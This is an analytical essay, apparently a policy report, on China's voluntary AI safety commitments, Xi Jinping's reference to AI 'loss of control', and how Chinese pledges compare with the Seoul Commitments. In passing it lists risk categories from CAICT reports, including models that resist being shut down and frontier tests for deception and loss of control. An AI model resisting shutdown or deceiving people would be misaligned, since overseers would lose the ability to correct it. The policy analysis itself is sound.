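The word "control" is as ambiguous as *anquan*. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) notes that Chinese literature has no established definition of "loss of control" for AI. Authors generally treat it as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on what they wanted to control.

Xi Jinping used the term "loss of control" (失控) in the opening speech at WAIC on 17 July 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that "controllability" (可控) has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy, where it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The explicit reference to loss of control was new. Xi had raised it in January about future technologies in general, but Arcesati knows of no earlier case in which he applied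 it specifically to AI.

Arcesati does not conclude that Xi shares the international safety community's worry about alignment. Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险) seems to be weak evidence that he does. Inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design, but CAICT's January report had used the same pair of terms six months earlier, and its "inherent" risks ranged from polluted training data and hallucination to models that resist being shut down, so Xi could have meant any of these.

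The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay that Arcesati reads as a sign that the Party is leaning towards a broader idea of human control, one that includes preserving people's judgement and power. On that view, people could lose control gradually by handing their decisions over to AI, even if no model ever disobeyed them.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, writing in the same DigiChina forum, sees a "subtle but meaningful" shift and connects it to China's progress in AI. When Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that the models are close to the frontier, leaders who want foreign customers and influence have reason to show that they share foreign worries. Lu leaves open whether action will follow. Arcesati suggests watching whether the speech leads to more technical safety research or to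 tighter regulation of companies. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release.

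## What the company commitments promise and why observers disagree about them

The six promises that the AIIA published in December 2024 fill about a page. In the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), the signatories promise to:

1. appoint a leader and a team for AI safety, set "realistic safety risk baselines", and manage risks from development to deployment, with "appropriate" measures for open-source releases;
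2. red-team their models before releasing or updating them;
3. protect training data from tampering, and keep business secrets and users' data private;
4. monitor their hardware and software, try to break into their own systems, and plan for security incidents;
5. disclose their safety measures, and tell the public what a model can do, where its limits lie and what risks it may carry;
6. research the risks of new applications such as AI agents and robots, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements".

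Much of this is ordinary corporate security, and a bank could make the same promises about data and infrastructure. When companies test large models, they are to prioritize reasoning, decision-making and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The commitments don't mention weapons or cyberattacks, and the phrase about "uncontrollable elements" comes closest to addressing frontier risk. They also don't mention politically forbidden content, so the argument in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that "safety" here mostly means political security has to rest on other documents.

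The promise to red-team goes beyond what Chinese law requires. ChinAI cites an interview in which Zhang Linghan, a law professor who studies AI governance, said that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and their reports to the government.

The signatory list uses legal names, so some familiar companies are hard to recognize. "Beijing DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Shanghai Xiyu" is the start-up MiniMax, and ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 was one of the most discussed Chinese models of 2026, is not on the list.

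### The missing thresholds

Singer compared the promises with the Seoul Commitments, which AI companies from several countries had made seven months earlier. Both sets of signatories promise to red-team their models, describe the models' capabilities and limits, and build an organisation responsible for safety. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concludes that the Seoul Commitments directly inspired the Chinese text. The Chinese companies promise more on data and infrastructure. Their text also includes a line on open-source models, which suits companies that release many of their best models openly.

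The Seoul signatories also made a commitment that the Chinese text lacks. Hemmadi (2024) reported in *AI safety institutes form network* that they agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks become "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks. If a Seoul signatory's testers found that a new model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the company would have to fix the model or withhold it. An AIIA signatory has promised to run the test, have a procedure for dealing with risks and inform the public of them, but it could do all of that and still release the model.

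This matters most for open models, because a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Its best chance to prevent misuse is when it decides whether to release the model, and the Chinese text's only guidance on that decision is the word "appropriate".

The promise of "realistic safety risk baselines" is the closest the commitments come to a threshold. The Chinese wording in the 2025 version is closer to "baselines that fit actual needs" (符合实际需求). Each company decides what its needs are, and the text does not require it to delay a model that falls short of the baselines.

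CAICT's staff already knew how risk thresholds work. When they asked signatories in early 2025 to describe what they had done, they cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Concordia AI. In its January 2026 report, CAICT goes further and advises developers to define how much frontier risk they will accept. It gives the example of OpenAI, which sorts risks into four levels and, as CAICT describes it, deploys only models rated medium or below. For everyday legal red lines, such as personal data and copyright, CAICT uses Alibaba as its example. By then 18 companies had told CAICT about their safety practices, but it still took its example of a frontier limit from the United States, perhaps because no Chinese company had given it one.

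### What CAICT did next

CAICT asked companies to explain, by 15 March 2025, how they had organised their safety teams and what datasets they used for testing. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. Concordia AI saw "serious implementation intentions" in this, and most voluntary pledges do get less attention from their organisers.

The companies provided less than was requested. In July, CAICT and the AIIA opened a website with short summaries of 43 practices. CAICT says they cover subjects including team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency plans, but Concordia AI found that they give little detail about any particular company. Eighteen companies contributed. If all of them were signatories, four of the 22 signatories contributed nothing.

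CAICT also has not shown that the summaries are true. When it announced the 2025 Framework, it planned to use "testing and verification" to put the promises into practice. Six months later, in its January report, it still described testing as a possible future way to confirm what companies had disclosed.

The website also showed five new signatories. Honor and Vivo make phones, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin sell cybersecurity, and ZTE makes telecom equipment. They are substantial companies, but none is a leading developer of frontier models.

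### The 2025 Framework

CAICT led the drafting of the revised version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The drafters kept the substance of the first five promises, rewrote the sixth, and added a seventh.

The sixth promise now includes assessing how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and preventing abuse "in high-risk scenarios". This fits Yu's warning, on the day of the release, about CBRN misuse, although the text does not mention any weapons. The drafters also cut the reference to agents and robots, and Concordia AI noted that they did not define the frontier risks.

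They also cut the words "uncontrollable elements". The original had asked companies to study whether AI systems might behave in ways that people can't control, while the new text is about how people might misuse them. The Framework therefore gives more attention to misuse and less to loss of control, both of which are frontier risks. The change may not mean less concern about agents, since the AIIA organised separate commitments on agent safety in February 2026.

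Under the new seventh promise, companies are to join international dialogues on AI safety, share their experience of managing risks, teach the public about AI, and help close the global "intelligence divide".

### Did DeepSeek drop out?

In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". If true, this would matter because DeepSeek was then China's best-known AI company. A reader replied online that the article was misleading because the second round was only a plan for future work, so companies had not signed it. The reader added that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the first round.

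CAICT's documents don't fully support either side. The preamble states that "members of" CnAISDA launched the Framework, and those members are universities, laboratories and think tanks. CAICT's announcement names the institutions whose representatives released the Framework on stage, but it doesn't name any company that signed it. The January report likewise gives 22 signatories for the original commitments but doesn't give any for the Framework. DeepSeek was absent from the second round only in the same sense as every other company.

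But the Framework is a set of seven promises in the same form as before, not a work plan, and its preamble calls them a "code of conduct". The plan for disclosure and testing is in CAICT's announcement, which mentions working with "signing companies" (签署企业) to carry out the Framework. CAICT seems to treat the companies that signed the first version as bound by the second, although they never publicly agreed to the new wording.

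It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek disclosed anything, because CAICT's report doesn't name the 18 companies. At most five of them were new signatories, so at least 13 of the original 17 took part, again assuming that only signatories did. DeepSeek was probably one of them. Even if it wasn't, there is no good evidence that it withdrew.

### Compliance by late 2026

Singer had hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul Commitments at the Paris summit in February 2025. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy whose author attended events in Paris, reported that two more, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined Zhipu, which had signed in Seoul. The organisers added them to a web page two days before the summit without an announcement. Nvidia and an American start-up joined at the same time, bringing the total from 16 to 20. CAICT still counted 20 in September 2025, so the more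 prominent Chinese companies that Singer's hope depended on, such as Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, had not signed.

Elmgren and colleagues found in October 2025 that none of the three Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments. A late 2025 table by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on extreme risks, listed the safety framework of Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) as published, with implementation under way. But the next edition, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), found that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published framework, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The later finding is more detailed and probably the better one.

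In the index, seven experts grade nine companies. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- for safety frameworks and DeepSeek got an F. All three got an F for risk assessment. These grades measure companies against something like the Seoul Commitments, not against what they promised the AIIA. Alibaba and Z.ai do better by the AIIA's easier standard. The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with safety work in both its model team and its security team, which is roughly what the first promise requires. It also credits Z.ai with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents. It lists no comparable progress for DeepSeek.

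Concordia AI reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September, then a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on Kimi's usefulness for cyberattacks in October. Each of these measures goes beyond a general promise to take safety seriously, but none is a published threshold.

Western companies have moved towards the Chinese position. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The contrast between firm Western limits and vague Chinese ones was accurate in 2024 but is now out of date, although these four companies still publish much fuller frameworks than Chinese companies do.

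### Concern about frontier risk

Singer calls what happened convergence. The drafters borrowed much of their text from a document about catastrophic risk, at a time when Chinese and Western scientists were signing joint warnings. Singer therefore argues that leading developers in both countries seemed to agree that powerful models need safeguards. Singer answers the objection that the Chinese text looks so domestic by saying that China often launches a home-grown version of an idea shortly before it joins the international one. In 2023, for example, China announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.

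CAICT's later behaviour supports this argument more than the text does. CAICT asked for testing methods and pointed companies to Anthropic's policy, which it had no need to do if it only wanted signatures. The "frontier" category in its updated benchmark also covers deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous domains, according to Concordia AI, though the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the benchmark.

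The drafters left out the Seoul text's provision about holding a model back, which is what made Seoul a document about catastrophic risk. If Singer is right, they had that text in front of them and copied the parts about teams, testing and transparency. The similar wording shows where the drafters got their ideas, but the omission may be better evidence of what they wanted. CAICT's ranking of loss of control as a medium-to-low priority also suggests that catastrophic risk was not a high priority for them.

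### Industrial policy

MIIT's job is to develop Chinese industry, and the commitments fit that job well. The companies make their promises "to seize this new round of development opportunities" and to use safety "to support high-quality development". The government wants AI adopted in the sectors the companies are to test for.

This reading also explains the missing thresholds. Singer suggests that red lines could have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show it was embracing AI, a few years after a crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage. The explanation is plausible, and Singer is also the analyst who makes the case for convergence.

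It is hard to find anyone who argues outright that the commitments are mainly industrial policy. Elmgren and colleagues come fairly close when they call frontier safety a "secondary priority" to development and growth, but they are describing Chinese policy as a whole. Two contributors to Graylin and colleagues make points that partly support this reading. Paul Triolo writes that Beijing often relies on overlapping institutions that mix research, industrial policy and standards, and he includes AI safety as an example, though he thinks outsiders should take China's safety community seriously. Alvin Wang Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, but this is evidence more about the companies that signed than about the institute that asked them to.

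The quotations are also weaker evidence than they look. "High-quality development" is a stock phrase of Chinese policy, and an official who was terrified of AI would probably use it too. And if the aim was to help companies sell, CAICT went about the disclosures strangely. A hospital choosing between Alibaba and Zhipu learns almost nothing from 43 generic summaries. (CAICT's certificates do that job much better.)

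### Diplomacy

The diplomatic reading fits the Framework better than the original. CAICT and its partners released the Framework at an international conference, in Chinese and English, in the name of a network that Elmgren and colleagues describe as "primarily" China's voice in global discussions. The same analysts noted in an earlier Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks and the need for coordination, even as it made AI an engine of growth.

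The commitments were clearly presented with foreign readers in mind. The English preamble describes self-discipline as a foundation for "gaining the trust of the international community", while the Chinese version mentions only "society's trust" (社会信任). CAICT's announcement also says that foreign participants had highly praised the companies' efforts.

Xiaomeng Lu argues in DigiChina's forum that China's leaders have more reason to show that they share foreign worries about AI now that Chinese models are catching up. Lu cites a call for binding red lines on AI by more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state, and thinks reassurance matters most in countries whose choice of supplier will affect the global competition. Lu leaves open whether the change in their approach is "strategic or opportunistic". On this account, a good reputation for safety wins customers as well as seats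 at meetings, so diplomacy and industrial policy are hard to separate.

Lu was explaining a speech by Xi, not the commitments, and the dates fit only loosely. The AIIA published its six promises in December 2024, weeks before DeepSeek's R1 made foreign governments take Chinese models seriously. Most of the text covers subjects such as encryption, which no foreign diplomat had asked for. Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek could have impressed the people who care about red lines more easily by signing the Seoul Commitments, as three smaller companies did. Beijing may have preferred a document of its own, which would make the motive diplomatic in a different sense.

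### One announcement, several explanations

Suppose a Chinese company announces a 50-person safety team and promises to red-team every model, but gives no threshold at which it would delay a release. A company that feared catastrophe might do this as a first step, before it knew how to measure the danger. One that wanted to reassure hospitals and banks would do the same, since a threshold might force it to hold back a launch. A company concerned mainly with foreign opinion could present the team and the promise at the next summit. And a company worried about the censors would need the team anyway, to test for forbidden answers.

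The announcement does not show whether a company fears catastrophe or only wants customers, because a company could make it for either reason. If the probability of announcing is 90 percent under both motives, the odds between the two explanations are the same after the announcement as before it. A binding threshold would be stronger evidence. If 30 percent of companies that fear catastrophe would publish one, but only 5 percent of those that only want customers would, seeing one should multiply the odds that a company fears catastrophe by six.

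With the same invented numbers, the absence of a threshold is only weak evidence that a company is not fearful. It would occur in 70 percent of the fearful companies and 95 percent of the others, so it lowers the odds that a company is fearful by only about a quarter. The 70 percent is plausible because competition can stop a worried company from making binding commitments, as Anthropic's case shows. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25 percent. Yet in February 2026 the company replaced its binding unilateral commitments with recommendations for the whole industry.

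Stronger evidence would be a company holding back a finished model because of its own test for biological weapons, without a government order and with rivals about to launch, since neither sales nor diplomacy would explain that well. Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 is the nearest case so far. But Graylin and colleagues note reports from July 2026 that officials were considering limits on exports of the best Chinese models, so Zhipu may have had other reasons to be careful.

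CAICT's actions could also provide evidence for one reading or another. It could name the models that fail its frontier tests, at the risk of losing the companies that volunteer for them. An institute that mainly wanted to promote those companies would be unlikely to do this. Making the commitments a condition for certificates or government contracts, without ever adding a threshold, would support the industrial reading. The diplomatic reading would be more plausible if companies briefed foreign officials on dangerous capabilities but didn't test for them in products sold only in China.
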